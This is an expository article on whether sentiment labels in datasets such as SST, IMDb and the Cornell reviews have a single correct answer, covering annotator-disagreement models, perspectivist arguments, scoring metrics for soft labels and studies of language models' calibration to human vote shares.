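Modelling how each annotator answers has advantages over taking a vote. If one annotator calls every lukewarm review positive, that person's "positive" is weak evidence but their "negative" is strong evidence, and the model weights the two answers accordingly. An annotator who clicks "positive" 90% of the time whatever the text says has no influence. Even someone who always gives the wrong answer is useful, because the model can reverse the answers, although Passonneau and Carpenter warn that it can't distinguish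 right answers from wrong ones if too many annotators are like this.

### How the model treats a consistent minority

The same procedure works badly when some annotators consistently see things differently. Suppose five readers label 100 sentences. They all call 40 positive and another 40 negative. The remaining 20 recommend crude comedies. Readers A, B and C call all of these negative, and D and E call them all positive.

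By majority vote, 40 sentences are positive and 60 are negative. Step 2 then produces these error tables:

| Answers "positive" to | A, B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 sentences taken as positive | 100% | 100% |
| The 60 sentences taken as negative | 0% | 33% |

For a sentence about a crude comedy, the product for "negative" is 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.07. The product for "positive" is zero, because in these tables A, B and C never label a positive sentence negative. The model therefore gives all 20 sentences a probability of 1 of being negative, and further rounds change nothing. (Programs usually add a small amount to each count to avoid zero probabilities, but that would make little difference here.) In the model's estimates, D and E mislabel a third of all negative sentences as positive.

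If two more readers with D and E's taste joined, the vote on the 20 sentences would be four to three the other way. The model would then classify A, B and C as the unreliable readers. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus* that models of this type treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators, not ambiguous texts.

Walter and Irwig had pointed out the same difficulty in medicine. They analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, in which three radiologists looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. By the model's estimate, the second radiologist missed 36% of cases, and the other two missed 24% and 25%. Walter and Irwig concluded that the second radiologist was either less accurate or using different diagnostic strategies, but added that the other two might have tended to make the same mistakes, which would make them both seem more accurate than they were.

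### What would count as evidence for a hidden fact

The independence assumption can be tested. If D and E had each independently mislabelled a third of the 60 negative sentences, both would have been wrong on about 7 and exactly one on about 27. In the example, they mislabel the same 20 sentences and no others, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

Walter and Irwig describe a general version of this check, which compares how often each combination of answers occurs with how often the model predicts it. With two labels, the check needs at least four annotators. Three annotators provide only seven independent counts, and the model has seven quantities to estimate, so no counts are left over to test its fit. Walter and Irwig also warn that the test can easily miss real dependence between annotators.

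A model that assumes each text has a true label can fit the ratings badly even if that label exists. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, report that Dawid and Skene's model, which makes this assumption, fails to reproduce the distribution of real ratings. Their remedy lets some items be harder than others but keeps a "consensus" category for each. Careful raters can all misread the same difficult sentence, so their errors may coincide even if it has a true label.

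A good fit would not show that a text has one true sentiment. The model finds the single pattern that best accounts for the annotators' answers. That pattern could be the text's true sentiment or a habit most annotators share, such as treating sad subjects as negative.

Better evidence would have to come from outside the votes, as when a surgeon could in principle check a radiologist's reading. If sentiment is a hidden fact that people sometimes misread, dissenters should change their labels when they reread the text, and better annotators should agree more. The second check of IMDb's suspicious labels partly supports this, since more careful workers divided over fewer reviews, but 252 reviews split both groups. The assumption of a hidden fact therefore suits sentences like "Not one of the jokes falls flat", where a dissenter has probably missed a word. It has much less support where careful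 readers stand by opposite labels.

### The writer's intention and the typical reader

One way to check a label against something outside the text is to ask the writer, but then annotators are trying to report what the writer meant, not a property of the text itself. This account explains irony better than the others do. If someone who hates morning classes writes "I love morning classes", they are complaining, and a reader who takes it as praise has misunderstood, even if most other readers do too.

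Defining a text's sentiment as what its writer intended is a problem when the intention doesn't show in the text. If a critic means to write a rave but produces a paragraph of faint approval, it seems odd to call the paragraph enthusiastic, and no reader could be expected to know what the critic meant. A defender of the definition can answer that only intentions for which the text gives some evidence should count. That deals with the failed rave, but someone must still decide how much evidence is enough, and for which readers, since a sentence can be obviously ironic to people who know the critic and seem sincere to everyone else.

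The intention also differs from the star rating, which can rest on impressions that the writer never tried to put into words.

On the typical-reader account, a sentence is positive if most people in some population read it as positive, so a survey can in principle measure its sentiment. Three crowdworkers can get the label wrong because they are a small sample, and asking more people brings it closer to the truth.

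Researchers have to state which population they are sampling, though, and large samples are expensive. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that capturing a representative spread of opinion on one text requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the population of interest, whereas SST has three ratings per phrase. They mention a study of toxic language that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

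If nearly all readers missed the irony in a complaint, its typical-reader label would be "positive". This is a fatal objection only if the label was supposed to record what the author meant. A distributor choosing a critic's sentence for a film poster needs to know how passers-by will take it, even if they misread it. The typical-reader account has more trouble with a text that divides readers evenly, because there is no typical response to report.

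### The case against a single correct label

Such splits led some researchers to doubt that every text has a correct label. Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm argued in 2011 that subjective language tasks may lack a real ground truth. Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) reports that Alm suggested judging answers by whether they are acceptable rather than right. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) questioned whether crowdsourced labels point to a single truth and proposed considering a range of reasonable interpretations instead.

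Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, apply the criticism to sentiment analysis among other tasks. They compare labelling with machine translation, where researchers have long accepted that a sentence has several good translations and score programs against more than one. They think the same is true of labelling tasks, perhaps to a lesser extent. Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. Federico Cabitza and colleagues set out perspectivism more formally in 2023, in what Xu and Jurgens describe as a call for models that integrate different viewpoints instead of collapsing them into a gold standard.

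Two claims in these writers' work are often read as one, but they need different arguments. The modest claim is that researchers should keep and publish each annotator's label, and the strong one is that no correct label exists for the annotators to find.

Most of the arguments support the modest claim, which doesn't depend on any view about truth. Plank asks researchers to release individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset. Someone who firmly believes in a hidden true sentiment has just as much reason to want them, because Dawid and Skene's method requires a record of who gave each answer and so can't be run on SST's published averages. The first and last of the four accounts therefore lead to the same practical advice.

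The strong claim goes further than much of the perspectivist literature. Basile and colleagues argue against relying on one ground truth because more than one answer is often correct and because, even when only one is, annotators disagree so much that it is hard to identify. Both reasons allow for correct labels. If "Light, cute and forgettable" is both a compliment and a complaint, then two labels are right, but "very positive" is still wrong. Plank accepts a single truth for questions like whether a picture contains a bird, and counts lapses of attention as errors, which presupposes a standard that the annotator failed to meet.

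Someone who holds the strong claim can reply that the standard is the annotator's own. A reader who overlooked "not one of" made a mistake because they would reject their label on a second look. This reply is consistent, but it implies that if an annotator sincerely insists that "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" is negative, nobody else can call the label wrong. Most people would say that this annotator had misunderstood the sentence.

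Perspectivism also has critics who would rather remove disagreement from test data. Basile and colleagues cite a 2009 proposal by Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman to test programs only on texts on which annotators agree, and a 2021 paper by Samuel Bowman and George Dahl that favours finding and eliminating biases and artefacts in the data. There is a good argument for clean tests, since a program's success on a sentence that splits readers three to two is partly luck, which makes programs harder to compare. Basile and colleagues answer that such filtering throws away information and hides the nature of the task. A filtered test can compare two programs more precisely while revealing less about how either will handle new reviews.

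In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) use both single labels and label distributions. Their annotators answered five questions about TikTok posts on a German state election. For the two questions with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667, such as whether a post was political, the researchers used majority labels. For the other three, including whether a post was intolerant, they kept the share of annotators who chose each answer. Most of the sentiment datasets described earlier have agreement below that threshold, so under this rule their shares would be kept too. But the rule applies to whole questions rather than single texts, so it would treat a rave that every annotator rated positive the same way as "gut-buster". Low agreement can also come from careless annotators.

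### Variation as an end in itself

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that researchers should preserve label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), not just to improve models. They say researchers first discarded this variation as noise, then began to use it as a signal.

Their argument is mainly about preference data, in which people compare a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They cite a study of two such datasets where annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of the disagreements were pure error. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, originally gave only the average of five people's scores, much as SST gives the average of three. Its makers have since released the individual scores.

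This is an ethical argument for the modest claim, and it doesn't depend on the strong one. Xu and colleagues distinguish annotation errors from legitimate variation, though they concede that separating the two is still difficult in practice. They want to protect the plurality of people's values. If a chatbot learns only the majority's idea of a harmful answer, everyone who holds another view has to live with the result.

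The argument seems weaker for film reviews. A reader who is outvoted about what a critic meant loses very little, and may simply have misread the critic. Xu and colleagues themselves place sentiment analysis in the middle stage, where variation is a signal. But their advice for cases that require a single decision still applies. They point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority and formally record the dissents. A sentiment dataset could likewise publish one gold label alongside the votes against it.

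### Disagreements in which nobody is mistaken

The strong claim has a counterpart in philosophy. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, considers cases in which two people hold opposite beliefs and neither is mistaken. Matters of taste are the usual examples. When two people disagree about whether sardines are tasty, most of us don't think either is mistaken, whereas at least one must be if they disagree about whether there are 25 chairs in a room.

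A short argument seems to show that when two people disagree about whether sardines are tasty, one of them must be mistaken. If sardines are tasty, the person who denies it believes something untrue, and if they aren't, the other person does. In either case, the untrue belief is a mistake.

Realists accept the conclusion and say that one of the two people is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Others deny that the two really disagree, because one means "I like sardines" and the other means "I don't". Kölbel objects that this misstates what they mean. Someone who thinks on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, and changes their mind on Wednesday after looking at more paintings, will say that Monday's belief was false. But they did prefer Matisse on Monday, so believing that Matisse is better must be different from believing that one prefers him.

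Kölbel's own solution makes truth relative to a perspective. The same belief can be true in one person's perspective and false in another's, and a person is mistaken when they believe something untrue in their own perspective. Applied to labels, this is the fourth account of ground truth, in which "positive" can be correct for one reader and incorrect for another.

Several philosophers have resisted this step. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends the view that one party may hold a false belief and yet be blameless, because both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, likewise argues that faultless disagreement is compatible with realism about taste. *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* objects that ordinary disagreement at least sometimes gives people a reason to reconsider,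 but faultless disagreement as the relativist describes it never does. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* points out that philosophers have used the same examples both for and against each of the main theories, so the examples alone won't settle the matter.

### Whether "this review is positive" is a matter of taste

Philosophers of taste discuss claims like "This film is good." "This review is positive" is usually a different kind of claim, though the two are easy to confuse. Muhammad and colleagues cite the philosophical literature on subjective disagreement when explaining how they chose gold labels for Nigerian tweets. In their example, one person says that the iPhone has a better camera than the Samsung, and another says the reverse. The two writers disagree about phones, but annotators who read the first person's tweet can prefer either phone and still agree that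 it praises the iPhone.

Muhammad and colleagues introduced a modified majority vote to settle disagreements among annotators. If two annotators choose "positive" and the third "negative", an independent annotator assigns the final label, so the majority doesn't automatically win. If all three choose different labels, the researchers drop the tweet. Each remaining tweet therefore has a single gold label, which makes sense if annotators are judging what somebody else thinks, but not if the sentiment of a tweet is a matter of taste.

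A claim about what a critic thinks can be false, and the critic can say so. Kölbel asks realists about taste how someone who knows all the relevant facts and reasons without error could still have a false belief about whether one film star is prettier than another. This question is hard to answer for taste but easy for reviews, because readers of a review never have all the relevant facts. The opinion is in the critic's head, and the text is incomplete evidence of it. Two careful readers can come to opposite conclusions about "I love morning classes", and one of them will be wrong. Hu's account fits this case well, whether or not it is right about taste.

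Readers also behave as if a text's sentiment were something to find out. They will probably change their label if they learn that the writer hates mornings, whereas a person who likes sardines has no reason to change their mind on learning that someone else doesn't.

Some disagreement would remain even if the critic answered every question. If the critic confirms that the film was pleasant, left no impression and deserves three stars out of five, one reader may still call the review positive and another neutral. Since they agree on what the critic thought, they must differ over how much approval the word "positive" requires. Their dispute is more like arguing about whether a man of 1.80 metres is tall than arguing about taste in films. Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, argues against the common assumption that faultless disagreement requires a special kind of word,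 such as "tasty", so "positive" might allow it as well. But a researcher can end this dispute by ruling that three stars count as neutral, whereas no such ruling would settle whether a food is tasty.

Whether two different labels conflict depends on the question the annotators were asked. If researchers ask readers how a review makes them feel, one may answer "amused" and another "irritated", and both answers can be right because each describes that reader's own reaction.

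### Guidelines that fix a standard and guidelines that invite opinions

Röttger and colleagues recommend that dataset makers choose deliberately between two ways of instructing annotators. Under what they call the descriptive paradigm, guidelines invite annotators to give their own views, and the dataset works like a very detailed survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply one standard set by the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its own rules needs prescriptive ones.

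They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, which 60 crowdworkers in three groups of 20 labelled as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
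| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Surprisingly, asking the control group for an objective judgement and giving them a short definition had no visible effect. They disagreed about much the same posts as the people giving personal opinions. Only the detailed guidelines made a difference. The figures would be less dramatic for ordinary posts, since Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

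A kappa of 0.78 means that the annotators applied the same standard, but not that the standard was good. An arbitrary rule, such as labelling every review that mentions popcorn as negative, would also produce excellent agreement. In a prescriptive dataset, low agreement means that annotators are misapplying the guidelines or that the guidelines have gaps, whereas in a descriptive dataset, agreement can at best measure how subjective the question is and is of little use for judging the quality of the labels.

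Prescriptive guidelines never cover every case, so annotators still have to use some judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each text, because otherwise researchers can't see which rule led to which label. In a sentiment dataset, two annotators might cite different rules for the same sentence, one about irony and one about mixed opinions. The researchers would know that neither annotator had misread the text and that they had to rank the rules.

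Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets whose creators neither encourage nor discourage subjectivity among annotators. The resulting labels neither represent an interpretable range of opinions nor follow one standard consistently.

### What the labels of SST, IMDb and Cornell should record

The choice between accounts of ground truth, like the choice between paradigms, depends on what the data are for. A studio that wants to know whether critics liked its film needs the writers' verdicts. The distributor with the poster needs the typical response of passers-by. A website that predicts whether a particular subscriber will find a review off-putting needs that subscriber's own judgement, so the fourth account is the right one for it. None of these uses requires settling whether texts have a true sentiment in general.

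Röttger and colleagues placed eleven datasets of hate speech and abuse on a scale from descriptive to prescriptive, but none for sentiment. SST's instructions told workers that the task was highly subjective and that the researchers had no right answer in mind, which would put it at the descriptive end. That suits SST's original purpose of modelling how the sentiment of a sentence arises from its parts. The writer's intention can't be the standard for most of those parts, because a critic doesn't intend a separate verdict for three words in the middle of a sentence. The project needed a measure of how a phrase usually affects people who know English, and an average of readers' ratings is a reasonable estimate of that.

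Each SST label is a rough estimate of how readers would rate a sentence, based on three workers' ratings, and the instructions didn't say which population those workers were meant to represent. This matters little when SST is used for training, since a model can learn the general pattern from thousands of imprecise ratings. It matters more when SST is used as a test, because scoring each prediction as right or wrong treats survey results as definitive answers. That does no harm for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", because any other three readers would almost certainly have agreed. But for a sentence near a class boundary, the label depends on which three people happened to rate it. The natural fix is to ask more readers from a stated population rather than look for a more authoritative judge.

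IMDb's single labels are sufficient for predicting whether reviewers liked the films, because each label comes from the reviewer's own rating and so has one correct answer. If 50 readers found a 9-star review lukewarm, its "positive" label would still be correct, though their responses would show that the review is a poor guide to its author's opinion. Researchers who use the corpus to measure how well a model identifies what a review conveys need readers' labels instead, at least for the reviews whose text and rating conflict.

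Cornell's full reviews have the same purpose and standard as IMDb's. By that standard, the team was right to fix the four automatic misclassifications in version 1.1, but not to switch six labels against the reviewers' own star ratings.

The Cornell snippets show the clearest mismatch between label and purpose. Pang and Lee needed labels that recorded whether each sentence was favourable, but the labels record the verdict on the whole film. They can still work as training data, because most sentences that critics' websites pick out do reflect the verdict. Whether they work as test data depends on the task. For example, "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine" is labelled "positive". That label is correct if the task is to guess from one line whether Rotten Tomatoes marked the review fresh, but wrong if the task is to judge the sentence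 itself.

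## Scoring models against the spread of human judgements

If an SST label estimates how readers would rate a sentence, researchers can also use several methods to score a model on how well it predicts the readers' disagreement.

The most direct method is to use soft labels. If a text gets three positive votes and two negative ones, its label is 60% positive and 40% negative, and the model has to predict those shares. This requires several votes per text but no record of who cast them.

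A model can also predict each annotator's label separately. Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. In one, a shared network reads the text, and a small component for each annotator uses the result to predict that person's label. In the other, the model learns a list of numbers for each annotator and combines it with the text, which suits projects where thousands of people each labelled a few texts. The Jury Learning system builds on this second design and lets its user choose which kinds of annotators vote. All these models need a record of who gave each label and enough labels per person to learn that person's habits.

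Another option is to keep one label per text but add a class such as "mixed" or "complicated". Annotators of tweets rarely agreed on when to use such a label, and letting people choose several labels may work better. Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023), in *SeedBERT*, asked five people about the emotions in each of 500 clips from video film reviews. Kappa was 0.41 when annotators had to name the main emotion and 0.71 when they could select every emotion present, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the second is an average of kappas for six yes-or-no judgements. In one clip, the speaker called a film's action sequences "a lot better" than the "incoherent" ones in a typical Michael Bay film, and annotators were divided over whether the main emotion was happiness, anger or disgust.

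The easiest option is to keep the gold labels and report accuracy separately for texts with high and low agreement. Nangia and Bowman, for example, scored BERT separately on the SST-2 sentences where all five workers agreed. On the disputed texts, though, the model still gets no credit for an answer that two out of five readers would give.

### What SST, IMDb and Cornell can supply

SST's main release gives only average scores, but Stanford NLP's SST page has a separate download called "Dataset raw counts". Judging by the name, it should contain the workers' individual ratings, with three slider positions per phrase. Potts and colleagues also distribute, with DynaSent, the five new votes they collected for each SST development sentence. According to the *dynasent datasheet*, DynaSent's responses include anonymized worker IDs, which are necessary for a model to make separate predictions for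 each worker.

The Cornell snippets have reader votes too, although Pang and Lee collected none. *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) used a version in which 4,999 snippets have an average of 5.55 labels each. IMDb is the least useful of the three datasets for this kind of scoring. Readers' votes exist for the 1,310 test reviews flagged as suspicious, but those reviews are a poor sample of the corpus.

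| Alternative | Data it needs | SST | IMDb | Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several votes per text | Five votes per development sentence; probably three ratings per phrase | 1,310 suspicious reviews only | 4,999 snippets; no full reviews |
| Predictions per annotator | Votes, annotator IDs and many texts per person | Only if the votes come with IDs | No | Only if the snippet votes come with IDs |
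| "Mixed" class | Annotators who could choose it | Development set, as relabelled | No | No |
| Results by level of agreement | Votes on the test texts | Development set | 1,310 suspicious reviews only | 4,999 snippets |

### Four scores applied to one sentence

Let pₖ be the share of readers who chose label k, and qₖ the probability that the model gives to it. The main scores are then:

Cross-entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ qₖ

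Manhattan distance = Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ), where mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ) / 2

Error rate per annotator = annotators whose label the model got wrong / all annotators of the text

Lower scores are better on all four measures. Cross-entropy penalizes the model for every vote. The penalty is 1 for a vote for a label that the model gave 50%, and 6.6 for a vote for a label that it gave 1%. The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares and runs from 0 to 2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set with the midpoint between them and runs from 0 to 1.

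Three of DynaSent's readers labelled "Nothing is sacred in this gut-buster" positive and two labelled it negative. Suppose two models both answer "positive", one with 99% confidence and the other with 60%. The first model's cross-entropy against the readers' votes is −0.6 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.01, or 2.67 bits, while the second model's is 0.97 bits.

| Score | 99% confident | 60% confident | Best possible |
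|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority vote | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Cross-entropy | 2.67 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate per annotator | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The models tie on accuracy, and would still tie if scored against SST's own label, "negative". The less confident model does better on every score that compares distributions. Both have the same error rate per annotator because each gives one answer for all five readers. A model with information about which two readers dislike crude comedy could reduce that rate to zero.

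As the table's last column shows, a perfect prediction for this sentence has a cross-entropy of 0.97. A model that gives only 60% to the right label of a unanimous sentence scores 0.74, which is lower and therefore better, even though its prediction is off by 40 points. The average cross-entropy over many texts therefore depends partly on how much readers disagree about them. Subtracting the cross-entropy of a perfect prediction removes this dependence and gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both measures are still infinite if a model gives 0% to a label that even one reader chose.

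The order of the classes also matters on a scale such as SST-5's. If all readers choose "positive", a model that puts all its probability on "very positive" and one that puts it all on "very negative" both have a Manhattan distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance measures how many steps along the scale the predicted probability would have to move to match the readers' choices, so it is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

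### Training on votes

Potts and colleagues trained DynaSent's second model on vote shares by repeating each DynaSent sentence once per vote. A sentence with three positive votes and two negative ones appears three times as positive and twice as negative, and a "mixed" vote adds one positive and one negative copy. They found that this "consistently led to slightly better models" than training on majority labels, and concluded that the disagreement is stable and informative.

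DynaSent doesn't report the size of the gain from training on vote shares, and some of it may come from extra data. Of the 94,459 training sentences in the first round, 13,971 (15%) had a "mixed" majority or no majority. Training on vote shares lets a model with only positive, negative and neutral classes use those sentences.

Alies and colleagues measured the effect on predicted distributions. They trained three older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) on the Cornell snippets, on comments labelled for emotion, and on posts labelled for hate speech. Only the snippets are sentiment data. They were mainly interested in datasets that publish one label per text, so they also tested whether the uncertainty of a model trained on majority labels could be used to identify the texts people disagree about.

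They tried three standard techniques for this. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained copies of the model. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one model and averages the resulting predictions. Label smoothing moves a little probability from each training label to the other classes. The correlations below are between how evenly the model spread its probabilities and how evenly the annotators' votes split.

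| Training on the Cornell snippets | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Correlation with readers' disagreement | Errors in flagging disputed snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.150 | 0.08 | 41.6% |
| Label smoothing | 0.084 | 0.14 | 45.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.125 | 0.17 | 42.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.115 | 0.21 | 39.8% |
| Vote shares | 0.070 | 0.29 | 37.1% |

Label smoothing nearly halves the divergence from readers' votes, mostly by making the model less confident in all its predictions. It is the worst method for finding disputed snippets. It makes more errors than calling every snippet undisputed, which would be wrong for 42.8% of them. A low average divergence therefore doesn't show that a model can identify disputed texts, and researchers need to report a measure such as the correlation as well.

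Even the model trained on votes reaches a correlation of only 0.29. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because five or six votes are a rough measure of how disputed a snippet is. But the three uncertainty techniques also give different results. Alies and colleagues used each one to list the 100 snippets for which BERT's predictions were least certain, and only 18 snippets appeared on all three lists.

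For emotions, training on vote shares raised the correlation from 0.08 to 0.38 but slightly worsened the Jensen-Shannon divergence, from 0.34 to 0.38. For hate speech, it improved both measures.

These results cast some doubt on SeedBERT, which Sampath and colleagues designed to recover the annotators' distribution from a single label. It trains several copies of BERT that differ only in their random starting values, and treats each copy as an annotator. On their video clips, it identified the main emotion 31% of the time, compared with 20% for one BERT model. But a deep ensemble works in much the same way, and on the snippets its uncertainty tracked the readers' disagreement only weakly. It is also unclear why varying the starting values would reproduce differences in readers' tastes, for example in comedy.

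### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has given researchers shared datasets and scores for this kind of prediction. The 2021 edition combined language and image tasks, of which only humour was subjective. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) used only subjective tasks, on the grounds that training on merged labels is "obviously inappropriate" for them. These tasks mainly concerned misogyny, hate speech and offensive language.

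*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the Learning with Disagreements shared task, which drew 15 teams. Teams could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's label, or both. The organizers replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distances, citing work from 2024 on cross-entropy's counterintuitive properties. None of the four tasks was sentiment analysis, though the ones on irony and sarcasm came closest.

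In this table, the baseline gives every text the most common distribution or label from the training data. Lower scores are better, and scores in different rows aren't comparable.

| Task | Distribution: best entry | Distribution: baseline | Per annotator: best entry | Per annotator: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
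| Whether two questions mean the same, −5 to 5 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

On the irony data, the best entry's prediction of the share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by 26. These figures are half the Manhattan distances, which count the gap twice when there are two labels. The best entry also got 29% of individual votes wrong, and no other team predicted them significantly better than the baseline.

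Teams did far better on the last two tasks, where the same four people labelled every item. These annotators also explained their labels, and the three leading systems used the explanations. The task would have been much easier if a system could read an annotator's explanation of the label it had to predict. Film-review corpora have no such explanations.

The three systems that ranked highest at predicting label distributions all predicted each annotator's label first and then added up the votes. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. These examples helped a great deal, but details such as the annotator's age and gender made almost no difference. Another team, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity did help its smaller model. Opt-ICL's result fits the evidence on sentiment labels, where demographic group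 explains very little.

Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition scores therefore measure how well systems predict the judgements of people whose labels they were trained on. A company can't rely on those scores to tell how well a system will predict new readers' reactions to a review.

### Whether language models reproduce human disagreement

The most relevant recent evidence for sentiment comes from Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. They reduced the emotion labels in GoEmotions, a collection of online comments, to positive and negative. They then asked two small language models to label each comment and give a confidence between 50% and 100%, and compared this confidence with the share of annotators who chose each label. They also tested the models on sarcasm and offensiveness,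 which are not sentiment tasks.

| Qwen3 8B, positive or negative comments | Accuracy | Average gap from annotators' vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 76.9% | 24 points |
| Trained on majority labels | 82.6% | 25 points |
| Also trained to give reasons and a confidence | 82.4% | 16 points |
| Full method | 83.8% | 15 points |

Lu and colleagues found that training on majority labels made the model more accurate but brought its confidence no closer to the annotators' votes. Such training pushed predictions toward 0% or 100%, even for comments that divide people. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between confidence and votes did shrink slightly, from 22 points to 19, and the full method reduced it to 13. That method puts more weight on the label for comments with high agreement and more on the reasons for disputed ones, then rewards the model for confidence close to the vote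 shares. Its accuracy gain over majority-label training amounts to about six of the 519 test comments and could be chance, but the improvement in confidence is too large to be chance.

Models do much worse with finer categories. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models on 2,000 comments with 28 possible labels. Each model labelled each comment 40 times, with varying amounts of randomness, and its answers were treated as votes. The models' votes had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.45 to 0.59 from the human votes, compared with 0.30 for an older RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the collection the comments came from. If some of the 2,000 comments were in RoBERTa's training data, its score is better than it would be on new comments.

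Much of that divergence has little to do with the models' failure to reproduce disagreement between annotators. On comments where all annotators agreed, the language models' divergence was still between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four language models chose "disapproval" too often and "neutral" too rarely. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. Inoshita and colleagues reduced the divergence by up to 14% by adjusting the models' answers afterwards. They also point out that variation among 40 answers from one model is not equivalent to disagreement among 40 readers.

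Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reach a conclusion more favourable to the models, although none of their tasks is sentiment analysis. They took yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy. The three researchers and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts per study with the same instructions. All the models except the oldest agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

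To see whether models and people struggle with the same texts, the researchers set one human's labels aside and checked whether the other two humans agreed. In the seven more reliable studies, the models matched the held-out human on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of the texts where they split. In the seven less reliable studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

When three people choose between two answers and two of them disagree, the third is always in the majority. The 0.66 is therefore how often the models agreed with the two-person majority. That is better than chance, and it confirms that these texts are harder for models too, but it doesn't show that the models could predict a 60–40 split.

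The models' answers also varied more on the texts that divided the humans. In the more reliable studies, the probability that two randomly drawn model answers would differ rose from 0.075 to 0.25. A split of about eleven models to two would give 0.25, so the models still mostly agreed on texts where one human in three dissented. Some of those human splits must have been mistakes, but a panel of language models probably still understates how much readers disagree.

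Part of the human disagreement came from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study, Krippendorff's alpha among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. If a question is vague, a soft label partly measures how differently people understood it, and a model that predicts the label well has also learned those differences.

### Small samples, careless votes and cost

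Five votes are a poor estimate of what readers in general think. If 60% of all readers would call a sentence positive, the standard error of the share among five of them is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) = 0.22

or 22 percentage points. Five such readers split three to two in favour of "positive" only 35% of the time, and 32% of the time most of them choose "negative". Estimating the share to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 92 readers. On a single sentence, then, the example's 60% model might have matched the votes by luck.

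Test scores average over many sentences, however, so the errors in the votes largely cancel out, though how well they cancel depends on the score. If 90% of all readers would call a sentence positive and five of them vote, then averaged over many such sentences, a model that predicts 90% has a cross-entropy of 0.47 and one that predicts 99% has 0.68, so the accurate model scores better. With the Manhattan distance, the accurate model gets 0.24 and the overconfident one gets a better 0.20, because five readers usually agree unanimously on such a sentence and the overconfident model is then closer to their votes. Cross-entropy is harder to interpret, but with few votes it is the safer choice for ranking models.

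Small samples also make a distance of zero unrealistic. If a sentence's true split is 60–40, a model that predicts those shares exactly will still be a Manhattan distance of 0.33, on average, from the votes of five randomly chosen readers. The best irony entry's 0.42 may therefore be closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

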